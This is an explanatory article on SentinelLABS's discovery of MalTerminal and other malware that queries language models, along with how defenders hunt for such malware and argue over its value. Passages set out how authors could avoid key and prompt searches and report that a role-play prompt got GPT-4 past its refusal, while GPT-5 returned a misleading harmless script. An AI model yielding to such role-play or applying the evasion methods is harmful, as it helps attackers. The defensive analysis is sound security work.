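# Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade and SentinelLABS on malware that uses large language models

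## Who Guerrero-Saade is, and what counts as LLM-enabled malware

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, known to much of the security industry as JAGS, is a researcher who analyzes malicious software (malware) to find out what it does and who built it. He led SentinelLABS, the research arm of the American security company SentinelOne, and founded its conference, LABScon. In September 2025, three of his colleagues, Alex Delamotte, Vitaly Kamluk and Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, made public a program they had named MalTerminal. It may be the earliest known malware that uses a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text or program code from written instructions, to write its harmful code. Ordinary malware carries that code inside itself, and much of defenders' work depends on this. The discovery raised the questions of whether defenders could still find such programs, what attackers gain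 by using an LLM this way, and how new the technique is.

### Career and present role

Guerrero-Saade came to cybersecurity from philosophical logic and the philosophy of AI, according to the notes in *Three Buddy Problem* for a live session he held with Raiu and Naraine. He advised the government of Ecuador on cybersecurity and national security. In 2014, according to RSA Conference's *Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade*, he joined GReAT, a team at the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky that had become known for its work on Stuxnet, Flame and other tools of state espionage and sabotage. He was later "Research Tsar" at Chronicle, Google's security business, and co-founded the security company Stairwell. At SentinelOne he wrote or co-wrote analyses of HermeticWiper, which erased Windows machines in Ukraine in early 2022, and AcidRain, which disabled modems across Europe at about the same time.

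Since then he has turned to language models, mostly as tools for others in his field. In July 2026 he and Bernadett-Shapiro published a benchmark that tests whether a model can sustain a long malware investigation and drop its conclusions when new evidence overturns them. He also co-hosts a weekly podcast, Three Buddy Problem, with the journalist Ryan Naraine and Costin Raiu, who used to run GReAT.

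His title has changed several times. In May 2025, four months before the MalTerminal talk, SentinelOne called him Executive Director for Intelligence and Security Research. By the end of that year he was a vice president and Senior Technical Fellow. The podcast's notes for 8 August 2026 mention "JAGS's promotion" without naming the new post, but LABScon's *Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade* (2026) gives his title as Distinguished Fellow and Advisor to the Executive Leadership Team. That title is advisory and does not make him head of the laboratory. Even in 2025 he did not run its daily output alone, since LABScon (2025) lists Chris St. Myers as Director of SentinelLabs, in charge of producing its threat intelligence.

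LABScon has probably ended. SentinelOne announced the fifth edition in April 2026 and gave no hint that it would be the last. The invitation-only meeting was scheduled for 16 to 19 September in Scottsdale, Arizona. Five days before it opened, the notes to the podcast Three Buddy Problem listed "LabsCon, the last one, and JAGS on his keynote" as a topic, and the 25 September episode included a "Last LABScon wrap-up". This is good evidence because LABScon's founder co-hosts the podcast, but there is no known company statement confirming it.

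### Whose research, and whose words

The Hacker News (2025) credited the MalTerminal research to Delamotte, Kamluk and Bernadett-Shapiro. Delamotte is a threat researcher who specialises in the overlap between crime and state-sponsored hacking, and the conference programme listed the talk under her name. Bernadett-Shapiro, who helped start OpenAI's first programme for evaluating the cyber capabilities of its models, presented it with her. Guerrero-Saade's role was institutional, as he held the senior research post at the company and had founded the conference where they spoke.

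SentinelOne's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, the written version of the talk, neither names nor quotes Guerrero-Saade. The company's list of his posts, *Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade*, shows nothing between a March 2024 analysis of a Russian-linked wiper and the July 2026 benchmark. The

 post's conclusion that LLMs in malware are "a qualitative shift in adversary tradecraft" is therefore the judgement of its three authors and the laboratory that published it. He may well agree, but running the research group does not commit him to everything it publishes.

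Under his own name, Guerrero-Saade has addressed a related subject, how attackers and defenders use AI. His keynote at the same 2025 conference was about defence. According to the company's summary in *LABScon25 Replay*, he said language models offer cheap, nearly unlimited capacity for evaluating things, which defenders could use to stop depending on scarce experts. A few months later, in a signed passage in SentinelOne's *Cybersecurity 2026* (2025), he wrote, "Attackers will harness AI as a force multiplier long before defenders do," because they have clear financial motives and no procurement cycles. His main example was a group of Chinese operators who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into organisations, with one operator reaching thirty targets. That example involves people directing an AI agent from outside, not a malicious program that queries a model by itself,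 and the passage does not mention MalTerminal.

SentinelOne also has money at stake, because it sells software that protects computers, cloud systems and AI tools. According to SentinelOne's *The World's Elite Security Researchers Head to Arizona for LABScon 2026*, its customers include nearly one-fifth of the Fortune 500. *SentinelOne CEO's 5 Boldest AI Statements At OneCon 2026* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Tomer Weingarten, told the company's own conference in October 2026 that "every assumption security was built on" had been shattered within a year. SentinelOne gains when buyers believe that older defences no longer work. SentinelLABS promises "no sales pitches, no nonsense", but it is part of SentinelOne.

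Guerrero-Saade's forecast has the same difficulty. In it, he argues that the market badly needs organisations to turn raw model capability into security products, and his employer is an obvious candidate to do so. He also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, which ties him to a model developer.

SentinelLABS's commercial interest does not make its MalTerminal findings false, and its post includes much that a salesman would have left out. SentinelLABS calls LLM-enabled malware "limited and largely experimental", reports no sign that anyone had used MalTerminal against a victim, and describes the whole class of programs as brittle. It also published the files' digital fingerprints, so that rival researchers with access to the same collections can look them up. The commercial interest is more of a reason to doubt the broad claims about shifts and nightmares for defenders than the descriptions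 of particular files.

### How defenders recognise and search for malware

Security software has traditionally recognised malware by its signature, a fixed pattern found in a known malicious file. An analyst takes the pattern from a part of the malware that no legitimate software shares and distributes it to customers' machines, where a scanner checks each file for it before the file runs. This method is fast and seldom raises a false alarm, but it works only if somebody has already seen the code or something very like it. Most products therefore also monitor running programs and intervene when one starts, for example, to encrypt every document on the disk.

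Researchers looking for uncatalogued malware use looser patterns, usually written as YARA rules. A YARA rule is a short description of text or bytes to look for, together with a condition that a file must meet. For example, a rule might match any Windows program that contains both a certain sentence from a ransom note and a certain web address. A rule can be as narrow as a signature, or broad enough to match thousands of files that share only one odd feature.

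Researchers can run YARA rules on files collected by VirusTotal, a service that Google owns. People all over the world upload files they find suspicious, and VirusTotal scans each one with many antivirus programs and keeps a copy. A researcher can set a rule to check new uploads as they arrive. A retrohunt instead searches the files VirusTotal already holds, so a new rule can find a program that has gone unnoticed for months. Delamotte and her colleagues ran a retrohunt over a year of uploads.

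VirusTotal's collection holds only files that somebody chose to upload, which limits what anyone can conclude from it. The uploader may be a victim, a developer who made a mistake, or the malware's own author checking whether scanners detect it. Finding a file there therefore proves very little about whether it ever harmed anyone.

Most developers rent a large language model from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic and reach it over the internet, rather than running one on their own machines. Each request from their software contains an API key (a secret string that identifies the paying customer) and a prompt (the written instruction for the model). The provider checks the key, runs the model on the prompt and sends back text. Malware can pass that text straight to the operating system as a command. For example, LameHug, a program that Ukraine's computer emergency team linked to the Russian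 hacking group APT28, prompts the model to act as a Windows system administrator and supply commands that gather information about the infected computer.

The harmful commands are then not in the file when it is scanned. They arrive later and may be worded differently each time. For this reason, Delamotte (2025) argues in *LLM Malware In the Wild* that static signatures fail against such programs. She adds that inspecting network traffic helps less than usual, because a malicious request to a commercial model looks just like a legitimate one. Her claim about signatures is right for the generated code but not for the whole file. The code that contacts the model and carries out its answer is as fixed as any other software, and a program that uses a commercial model has to get a key and a prompt from somewhere.

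### Five hostile uses of a language model

SentinelLABS began its study by separating five things people mean by "AI malware." The simplest is malware that uses AI as a lure. Criminals have long disguised malware as whatever is popular, which now includes AI assistants. Rkor, ransomware for Android phones, posed as an LLM chat app. The attack hardly depends on whether the app contains a working model.

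In another group of cases, the model belongs to the victim. A company connects an LLM to its email or documents, and an attacker plants text that the model treats as an instruction, a technique called prompt injection. For instance, an assistant that summarises incoming mail might process a message containing an instruction to forward the mailbox elsewhere. The company deployed the model without bad intent but left it open to abuse.

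Attackers also use models to draft phishing emails, help with code or sort through stolen data. SentinelLABS calls models used this way "hacking sidekicks". Underground sellers advertise products for this, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. SentinelLABS found that many of them are ordinary ChatGPT with extra instructions meant to get around ChatGPT's safety rules. In these cases the attacker uses the model directly, and the model isn't part of the malware.

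Some malware is written by a model. A criminal might ask for a routine that encrypts files, correct the code and deploy it. In September 2025 SentinelLABS judged such work immature: attackers seemed to be polishing the output by hand, and invented or unstable code held them back. That assessment was soon outdated. In October 2026 Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force described on Three Buddy Problem an automated pipeline, built on older Claude models, that produces Windows kernel exploits for about $180 per chain. An exploit is code that abuses a flaw to gain control of a machine. It is one component of an attack, not a complete piece of malware, but it is among the hardest components to write.

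The fifth use is malware with a model as a working part, which is what SentinelLABS set out to hunt. SentinelLABS calls it "LLM-enabled" and "LLM-embedded" more or less interchangeably. Besides MalTerminal and LameHug, its examples include PromptLock, ransomware that turned out to be a university research project. "Embedded" can mislead, because a program that uses a remotely hosted model contains code to reach the model, not the model itself.

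The last two kinds are the easiest to confuse, but an analyst can tell them apart by checking whether the program still does its job without the model. AI-written malware does, because its author used the model only before releasing it. The victim receives fixed code, which an analyst can capture and turn into a signature in the usual way. LLM-enabled malware loses some or all of its function without the model, which can happen if the provider cancels the key or the model refuses a request or returns nonsense. One program can be both, if its author had a model's help in writing software that calls a model.

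Under the test, an API key inside a malicious file is not enough to make the file LLM-enabled malware. SentinelLABS found Rkor while searching for files containing such keys, but still counted it as a lure. Other infected files also contained keys but fell outside the definition.

Some programs are still hard to classify. SentinelLABS found scripts alongside MalTerminal that work the same way. They ask whoever runs them to choose between ransomware and a reverse shell (a hidden connection that gives an attacker control of the machine), then request the code from an LLM. This menu is meant for an attacker rather than a victim, so MalTerminal is closer to the sidekicks than the label "LLM-enabled malware" suggests.

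## How SentinelLABS found MalTerminal by hunting for keys and prompts

Delamotte and her colleagues started without a copy of MalTerminal, so they could not search for its code. Instead, they searched for the API keys and prompts that programs need to use a commercial LLM. Many developers hard-code both (write them directly into their software), so anyone who has the file can look for them.

SentinelLABS took a clue from LameHug, which it reported was carrying stolen keys for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Malware with several keys can keep working after the provider cancels one, so a file containing a cluster of keys seemed worth looking for. Fishbein (2026) gives a different account of LameHug in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*. Citing an analysis by the software company Splunk, she lists it as having no observed embedded key. Hugging Face requires a key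 with every request, but she leaves open whether LameHug carries one or obtains it while running. The two accounts may rest on different samples.

### Searching for keys

Each provider's keys have a recognisable format. Anthropic's begin with "sk-ant-" and Hugging Face's with "hf_", while OpenAI's contain an identifier written in Base64, which encodes data as ordinary letters and digits. A YARA rule can match the format without containing any particular key. According to Delamotte, the team's rule searched for OpenAI and Anthropic keys.

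The team ran its key rules over a year of VirusTotal uploads. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro report in *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* that this search found over 7,000 files containing more than 6,000 different keys. Most of the files were harmless. Paganini (2025) explains in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* that they were mostly accidental leaks, though some had links to real malware. The rules match a key that a developer leaves in a translation app in the same way as a key in malware.

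A key alone is therefore weak evidence that a file is malicious. If 10 of 7,000 matching files were malicious (the 10 is invented for illustration), an analyst would have to open about 700 files to find each malicious one. Neither the replay page for the talk nor Paganini's article gives the real number of malicious files.

Fishbein, a malware analyst at the security company Intezer, and Eran Segal of Kodem Security ran their own VirusTotal retrohunt with a rule that covered more providers. They found 647 different keys in 659 files, between 65% and 84% of which were Android apps. Fishbein singles out five plainly malicious files, or about 0.8% of the total. Three were copies of Mimikatz, a tool that steals passwords from Windows, one was a program she could not identify, and one was a backdoor called SolarMarker. She does not report that any of them used its key to query a model.

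The two hunts also produced very different totals. Only about 7% of Fishbein's keys, or roughly 45, were for OpenAI, and she found hardly any for Anthropic. The hunts took place at different times and used different rules, but that doesn't obviously explain such a large gap. The gap is a reason not to treat either total as a measure of how common LLM-enabled malware is. The security company Arctic Wolf found more than 22,000 files with AI-focused YARA rules between February 2025 and February 2026, but that figure isn't a good measure either, because it combines files containing AI-generated code with files that contact a model while running.

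SentinelLABS narrowed its matches by concentrating on files with several keys, reasoning that malware authors want spares, according to Cyber Security News' *LLM-enabled MalTerminal Malware GPT-4*. This helps, but innocent files and stolen data can contain several keys too. A pirated Italian dictionary for Android in Fishbein's collection contained 37 keys for three providers. Another file, a Windows program, had keys for OpenAI and two other services. Fishbein thought the keys had more likely been stolen from a developer's computer than put there on purpose.

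### Searching for prompts

The team also searched programs for hard-coded prompts. Prompts lack the standard prefixes that keys have, but they often share recognisable structures, such as an opening that assigns the model a role. An analyst can learn much more from a prompt, which describes what its author wanted the model to do, than from a key, which shows only that a program may use a certain provider.

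This search also returns a lot of harmless text, because thousands of ordinary applications contain prompts. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro therefore used a small, inexpensive LLM to score each prompt for malicious intent, so analysts could start with the highest-scoring ones.

Suppose a second filter in the earlier illustration kept 9 of the 10 malicious files and removed 99% of the 6,990 harmless ones. About 79 files would remain, and 9 of them, or 11%, would be malicious. These rates are also invented, and the replay page gives no error rate for the classifier that SentinelLABS used. But the example shows why combining weak clues can make a hunt practical when each clue alone would give the analyst too many false matches.

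SentinelLABS also found many tools besides MalTerminal by searching for prompts. Paganini quotes it as saying it found prompts for AI agents that break into networks, for generators of shellcode (small pieces of machine code that attackers run after exploiting a flaw), and for "a multitude of WormGPT copycats". SentinelLABS also listed an agent that searches for information about people, a tool that inserts vulnerabilities into code, and an assistant for security testers who use Kali Linux.

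Some of these have legitimate uses. A company may hire a tester to break into its own network, and the tester's prompts would look much like a criminal's. The classifier can find software that deserves attention, but an analyst still has to work out who built it and why.

### MalTerminal and its companion files

MalTerminal.exe is a compiled Python program for Windows. The person running it chooses ransomware or a reverse shell, and the program uses its hard-coded key to request the code from OpenAI's GPT-4. Two of its companion scripts, testAPI.py and TestMal2.py, offer similar menus. All these files were already on VirusTotal when SentinelLABS discovered their purpose.

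The researchers estimated MalTerminal's age from a web address it contains. The Hacker News quotes them as saying that the address is for OpenAI's chat completions service, through which software sends messages to a model, and that OpenAI deprecated the address in early November 2023. They concluded that the author had probably written the program before then. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, which leaves a window of about eight months. This dating is the basis for calling MalTerminal the earliest known malware of its kind.

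The dating is reasonable but not certain. A company that deprecates an address advises developers to stop using it, but the address may keep working for some time. The malware's author could also have copied it from an outdated tutorial in 2024. The evidence of age is the particular old address, since developers went on using chat completions widely. eSecurity Planet's *MalTerminal Malware Turns GPT-4 Into a Ransomware Factory* is too broad in calling the chat completions endpoint itself deprecated.

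The same collection included FalconShield, a defensive tool. It checks a Python file for certain patterns and uses a GPT model to judge whether the file is malicious. If the result is positive, FalconShield uses the model to write a malware analysis report. SentinelLABS considered the tool brittle. According to eSecurity Planet, the same person apparently wrote both FalconShield and MalTerminal.

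That would fit someone experimenting with attack and defence better than a criminal preparing a campaign. The script names also suggest testing. SentinelLABS found no evidence that anyone had deployed the tools and thought the author might have been building a proof of concept or a tool for a red team, a group that attacks an organisation with its permission to test its defences.

None of this rules out criminal use. An intruder could run MalTerminal on a computer they already controlled and choose from the menu. Evidence of that would have to come from a source other than VirusTotal, such as a copy recovered from a victim's machine. An investigator who recovered only the ransomware that GPT-4 had written might never connect it to MalTerminal. Still, there is no known victim, and a menu, some test scripts and an amateurish scanner are what one would expect from an experiment.

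Delamotte had described the findings more strongly in the conference abstract. She wrote that the key rule had triggered on "fully-weaponised binaries and scripts" that hand important stages of an attack to commercial AI services. She said the talk would cover several malware families that used models for tasks such as writing phishing emails, choosing among victims and generating harmful code on the infected machine. She also promised statistics on prevalence.

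The published findings are more modest. MalTerminal generates harmful code on the machine where it runs, but SentinelLABS could not show that anyone had used it in an attack. The main published statistics count files that contain keys, most of which are harmless files, so they are little help in estimating how common the malware is. LameHug fits the word "weaponised" much better, but it uses Hugging Face, which was not one of the two providers named in the abstract, and Ukraine's computer emergency response team had already reported it.

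The phrase is defensible if Delamotte meant only that the programs worked, but most readers would take it to mean that attackers were using them. The written post's description of LLM-enabled malware as "limited and largely experimental" fits the evidence better.

Guerrero-Saade has made no known public comment on this hunt. In his *JAGS LABScon 2025 keynote* (2025), he argued that the current phase of cybersecurity had failed and discussed what should replace it. The published description of the talk does not mention MalTerminal or the search for keys and prompts.

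### How an author could avoid the hunt

Defenders can use a key to recognise a file, and they can also report the key to the provider. Once the provider cancels it, MalTerminal can no longer get its code.

Providers may already be cancelling many of these keys on their own. Fishbein and Segal sent each provider a harmless request to see whether the keys in their collection still worked, and about 99.5% did not. The three that worked were all Google Gemini keys from Android apps. Fishbein infers that providers scan VirusTotal for their own keys and cancel the ones they find. That is plausible, but many of the files were old, and their keys may have expired or been replaced by their owners. If she is right, a malware author who uploads a program there to see whether antivirus software detects it could lose the key.

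A malware author can avoid this problem by using a model that needs no key. PromptLock does this through Ollama, software for running models on one's own hardware. A search for keys would miss PromptLock, which is a good reason to search for prompts too. That search could find it, because PromptLock contains a collection of hard-coded prompts, according to the network security company SonicWall.

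Attackers can also use other people's models. Fishbein cites a survey in which SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that maps internet-connected machines, found more than 175,000 Ollama servers exposed to the internet. Malware could send its prompts to one of these using only the server's address. At least one public service, Pollinations.ai, also accepts basic requests without a key. QuietVault, which steals developers' login tokens, looks for an AI tool already installed on the victim's computer and uses it to search for more secrets.

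An author who does need a key could leave it out of the file and have the malware fetch one from the attacker's server after infecting a machine, then fetch another if the provider cancelled the first. A copy on VirusTotal would then contain no key. Encrypting the key and prompt inside the file would also hide them from a simple text search, at least until an analyst decrypted them or ran the program.

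A more thorough approach is to put a server that the attacker controls between the malware and the model. The server would hold the key and the prompts, query the model and send the answer back to the malware. Neither the key rule nor the prompt search would then find anything in the malware itself. However, the attacker would have to run a server, whose address defenders can discover and block, as they do with ordinary malware.

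Commercial resellers also help attackers stay anonymous. Fishbein describes services that take cryptocurrency without checking the buyer's identity and then pay for an account with a leading model provider. The provider can still close the account for abuse, but the attacker can replace it cheaply, and the provider has no useful name to pursue.

In December 2025, SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* predicted that capable criminal groups would move to models they host themselves, where commercial providers cannot watch them. A search for exposed keys and prompts mostly finds malware developers who did not bother to hide them, and beginners and experimenters are probably overrepresented in that group. The original hunt therefore can't rule out that more careful attackers were also using LLMs in their malware.

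### Watching connections and behaviour

When a file contains nothing useful to search for, defenders can watch what the program connects to. But Delamotte warned that malicious requests to a commercial model look just like legitimate ones. Attackers tried to exploit this resemblance in a sample found by Akamai, a company that delivers and protects internet traffic, though they may not have used a model at all.

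The malware first tries to connect directly to a fixed internet address. If that fails, it contacts a server on Tencent's cloud, at an address ending in "/v1/chat/completions". OpenAI introduced this ending for requests to its chat models. Many other providers copied it, so an administrator who sees it in a log may assume that an employee's software is using an AI model.

The request's contents reveal the disguise. A normal request includes a key, the name of a model and a list of messages, but Akamai's sample sends only a single scrambled string. Akamai's researchers decoded the string, which appeared to be a first report on the infected computer. The server's replies contain similarly disguised instructions that let the attacker take screenshots, steal files, create an administrator account and otherwise control the machine.

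Akamai compared this with traffic to 151 model addresses used by its customers, all of which broadly followed the normal format. Akamai acknowledges that the attackers could have had a model running behind their server, but it found no sign of one. The malware is therefore an ordinary remote-control program with a misleading address, and there is no reason a hunt for keys and prompts would find it. Conventional tools worked better, since the file had already matched several YARA rules and VirusTotal showed it as malicious before Akamai began its analysis.

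Akamai recommends that organisations learn which AI services their staff should be using, then flag requests to unfamiliar addresses and requests that lack the usual fields. Checking the fields is harder than checking the addresses because encryption normally hides the contents of a request. It works only where an organisation decrypts its own outgoing traffic or monitors the program that sends the request.

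Neither check would work as well against SesameOp, a backdoor for long-term espionage. According to Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* (2025), its operators used a genuine OpenAI service as their control channel. The traffic went to an OpenAI address, so a list of approved AI services would let it through. A defender would have to ask why that program on that computer was contacting OpenAI.

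Defenders can also watch what a program does to the machine. Whatever code GPT-4 writes for MalTerminal, ransomware still has to encrypt files, and a reverse shell still has to open a connection to the attacker. In *Vibe Coded Malware*, Roedig, Murphy and Ryan tested a related idea on malicious shell scripts, which attackers often use against routers and cameras. AI-generated variants could evade analysis of their text but behaved largely the same when they ran, so they recommend relying more on behaviour.

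Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) makes the broader claim that AI-enabled malware needs no new method of detection. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 of them on its customers' computers. The company's products detected all 12 by ordinary means, including the samples' behaviour.

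Unit 42's evidence is narrower than its conclusion. Eight of the 12 samples were FunkSec, ransomware that researchers think was written partly with an LLM, and Unit 42 does not describe any of the others as querying a model while running. Its data from customers' computers ends in June 2025, before the public reports on LameHug and PromptLock. Unit 42 showed that its products could catch some AI-written malware and some malware disguised as AI software, but it had no LLM-enabled malware on customers' machines to test them against.

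## Whether calling a language model makes malware more capable

Building a language model into malware might make it harder to detect, and might also let it do things to a victim that ordinary software can't. SentinelLABS's phrase "a qualitative shift in adversary tradecraft" could cover both, but evidence that malware is harder to detect is not evidence that it can do more to a victim.

### The case for a real gain

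SentinelLABS argues that signatures cannot match harmful code that arrives only when the program runs. Ordinary malware can also download its harmful code late, but somebody has to write that code and run a server to deliver it. A commercial model writes and delivers the code, from an internet address that many companies need to leave unblocked.

Adaptation could matter more than concealment. Someone writing ordinary malware has to guess what will be on a victim's computer and write instructions for each situation in advance. A model can write commands to suit a description of the actual computer, with no person watching. That would help most when an attacker has infected more computers than anyone has time to explore by hand.

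Models can also search by meaning. In its December 2025 report on ransomware, SentinelOne gives the example of a Russian-speaking criminal who doesn't recognise "Fatura" or "Rechnung", the Turkish and German words for an invoice, among stolen files. A list of keywords could include those two words, but not every way a company might write about its debts or trade secrets in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. A model can look for those subjects however they are worded. SentinelOne was describing criminals who sort data after stealing it, but malware with the same ability could choose what to steal.

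### Why sceptics doubt it

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware attack, thinks attackers already had what models supply. "With malware, volume has never been the issue," he says in Expel's *AI malware*, noting that criminals had built networks of millions of hijacked machines before they had AI. Expel, which sells security services, says AI lets more people mount attacks but doesn't improve the best ones. Hutchins's point is strong evidence against predictions of a flood of malware, but weaker against the argument from adaptation, which concerns what one program can do on an unfamiliar machine.

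Generated code can also fail. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the output of criminal AI tools often contains significant errors that less skilled operators frequently can't spot. CSIS was discussing code that a person can review before using it. LLM-enabled malware runs the code as soon as it arrives, so no one can check it first. By contrast, an ordinary malware author can test a program once and expect each copy to run the same code.

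Small error rates add up over an attack with several steps. Suppose an attack needs five pieces of generated code and each works nine times in ten, a rate chosen only for illustration. If failures are independent, all five will work about 59% of the time. If the program can also recognise a failure and request a replacement, one retry at each step raises the figure to about 95%, provided that the failed attempt did not ruin the attack. With ransomware it may, because if a script encrypts a victim's files and loses the decryption key, the attacker can no longer restore them in exchange for payment.

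Depending on an outside service is another weakness because, as Paganini notes, a cancelled key can disable the malware. Ordinary ransomware can encrypt a disk without a network connection. An attacker who hosts a model privately escapes the provider's controls but has to run a server again, one of the burdens that a commercial model removed.

### LameHug

LameHug is the clearest case of hostile use. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload*, citing Ukraine's computer emergency team, describes it as a phishing attachment disguised as an AI image generator, with file names such as "AI_image_generator_v0.95.exe". One sample did generate a picture from the user's description, through Hugging Face, while a second thread (a part of the program that runs at the same time) called the function that queried a language model and did the malicious work.

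LameHug used a Qwen language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Ordinary code could have supplied the information-gathering commands instead. Windows comes with commands that list a machine's hardware, user accounts and network connections, and attackers have used them for decades. To write the prompt, LameHug's author already had to know what information to collect, and could probably have written the commands with little extra effort.

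The malware's author gained some concealment, helped by the program's disguise as an image generator, which has an innocent reason to contact Hugging Face. But the prompt still described what the program was meant to obtain, so an analyst who found it would learn much the same as from the commands.

The attackers sent LameHug to real targets in Ukraine, which sets it apart from MalTerminal. But a phishing email does not prove that the recipient opened the attachment, and no known public account establishes what the attackers obtained with LameHug. The attack shows that a group linked to Russian intelligence thought the technique was worth trying, but it does not show that the technique worked better than the group's ordinary tools.

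### PromptLock and the New York University experiment

The Slovak security company ESET (2025) announced PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware after finding samples on VirusTotal. PromptLock could copy and encrypt files, and ESET thought it might eventually destroy them too, although that function seemed unfinished. Academic researchers then contacted ESET, which added on 3 September 2025 that their prototype closely resembled its samples. ESET said this supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* states outright that PromptLock was a prototype created by Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University's engineering school, and his colleagues, which means it had no victims.

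The prototype tests the argument from adaptation more directly than LameHug does. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes an orchestrator, a program that takes an attack from exploring the computer to demanding a ransom, using a model to work out and write what each stage needs. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* identifies the model in the VirusTotal sample as gpt-oss:20b, a fairly small OpenAI model that anyone can download. The model wrote scripts in Lua, a compact programming language that runs on many operating systems. These scripts listed the victim's files, selected some to steal and carried out other parts of the attack.

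The researchers ran the prototype in several kinds of computing environment. They report that it found most of what it searched for, that the generated code generally ran as intended, and that the ransom notes were credible and tailored to the victim. They used "modest open-weight models", so the results weaken both the objection that such malware must depend on a commercial provider and any claim that generated code is too unreliable to use at all.

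But the prototype leaves out persistence (staying on a machine after it restarts), lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others) and advanced methods of avoiding detection. These are among the hardest parts of an attack on a company. Encrypting one computer does far less harm than reaching the backups and every server, which can stop the business. The researchers showed that a complete sequence was feasible under controlled conditions, as they had set out to do, but they did not compare it with a criminal gang facing defenders who were trying to stop it.

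Ordinary ransomware can already list, copy and encrypt files. The model's more distinctive contribution was deciding which files mattered and what to write to their owner. In criminal groups, people spend time making these decisions. If a model can make them well enough on each machine, the attacker saves labour and can deal with more victims.

NYU Tandon says the attacks required no coding knowledge. The researchers had to design and build the orchestrator, but someone who receives it finished may not need to know how to code. Neither does someone who rents finished ransomware from a criminal supplier, as many attackers already do. For the least skilled customers, the relevant comparison is therefore between a finished orchestrator and rented ransomware, both of which somebody else has built.

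### PromptFlux and QuietVault

Digital Watch's *Google flags adaptive malware that rewrites itself with AI* describes PromptFlux as an experimental program that queries Google's Gemini for new ways to rewrite and obfuscate its own code. Obfuscation changes how code looks without changing what it does, so that a signature for the old version no longer matches.

Ordinary software can also change malware's code by renaming parts of the program, rearranging them or encrypting them with a fresh key each time. A model could go further by solving the same problem with different code, which would be harder for a defender to anticipate with a fixed rule. But each rewrite brings a new risk of breaking the program, and if each version rewrites the one before it, an error can pass into all the later copies.

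When Google announced PromptFlux in November 2025, its Threat Intelligence Group wrote in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) that adversaries were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". PromptFlux is poor evidence for that claim because it is experimental and has no publicly known victim. LameHug supports the claim better.

QuietVault, a credential thief, uses AI tools already installed on a victim's computer. SentinelOne argues that the model's understanding of language lets the malware search more intelligently than pattern-matching software, but the company's own description of the prompt suggests a smaller gain. The prompt lists the folders to search, the system folders to avoid because they would cause errors, and the cryptocurrency wallets to look for, including MetaMask, Electrum and Ledger. An ordinary script could follow nearly all of those instructions. The malware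 then encodes and uploads what it finds in the usual way.

### Netskope's tests

Researchers at Netskope, a cloud security company, tested whether two commercial models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, would write attack code on request, and reported the results in *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered*. They asked for a Python script that would perform process injection and terminate other processes. Process injection means running code inside another program, where it may look legitimate, and attackers can terminate processes to shut down security software. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the script at once. GPT-4 refused at first, but wrote it after the researchers gave it the role of an automated tool for penetration testing (authorised attacks that check an organisation's defences).

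This test shows that those models' safety rules were easy to get around. SentinelOne reached the same conclusion from MalTerminal. But a script obtained this way also has to work on a computer its author has never seen.

ThreatCluster's *LLM-generated malware is improving, but don't expect autonomous attacks tomorrow* reports that Netskope found GPT-5's safeguards much harder to bypass than GPT-4's. When the researchers tried another role-playing prompt, GPT-5 returned a "safer" script rather than refusing, but the script did the opposite of what they wanted. They judged the model "operationally unreliable" for an attack with several steps.

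For malware, a harmless script that looks like an answer is worse than a refusal. Malware can be written to recognise a refusal and try another model, but it may run the harmless script without an error and leave the attack unfinished. An attacker can avoid this by using a model with weaker safeguards. At the time, that could mean using a less capable model, though the NYU results suggest a modest one was enough for simple tasks.

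All of these models are now old, and the leading models of late 2026 write far better code. The tests still help identify what can go wrong, but the failures they recorded no longer show what models can't do. Of the sceptics' objections, unreliability is the most likely to become outdated as models improve. Better models do much less to answer the objection that LameHug and QuietVault used a model for jobs that ordinary code could do.

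### Guerrero-Saade's position

Guerrero-Saade's position on this dispute in 2025 is not established. He may well have discussed it on Three Buddy Problem, which ran for about two hours most weeks while these programs were in the news, but the episode notes seldom attribute a view to any one of the three hosts. The show's transcripts are unedited and AI-generated, so anyone quoting him from one would have to check the speaker against the recording.

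The Security Conversations notes for 25 July 2025, titled *Microsoft Sharepoint security crisis*, do not list LameHug among the topics. According to the 29 August notes, the hosts reacted to Anthropic's report on attackers' use of Claude. The 14 November notes mention Anthropic's "conflicting self-promotion" over what it had called the first AI-orchestrated cyberattack. The phrase sounds sceptical, but it could reflect the view of any of the hosts or of whoever wrote the notes. That attack also involved an AI agent under human direction, not malware that queries a model.

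His signed forecast from the end of 2025 has the same limit, though its term "force multiplier" is closer in meaning to the acceleration SentinelLABS later described than to a new kind of capability.

Guerrero-Saade may have made a more recent statement in a LABScon 2026 keynote called "A Sober Analysis of AI Impact". SentinelLABS's *The Latest Threat Research and Intelligence* lists the talk without naming a speaker, but it is quite possibly his, because the podcast had promised a discussion of his keynote that month. The title suggests caution about large claims but doesn't specify which ones.

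### SentinelLABS's later view and the evidence from 2026

SentinelLABS became more cautious within three months. In its December 2025 report on ransomware, subtitled "An Operational Accelerator, Not a Revolution", it said that models were making criminals faster and helping them work in more languages, but that it saw no "fundamentally new category of attack or novel capability". It warned that treating a few cases as "a revolutionary change in adversary tradecraft" goes beyond the evidence.

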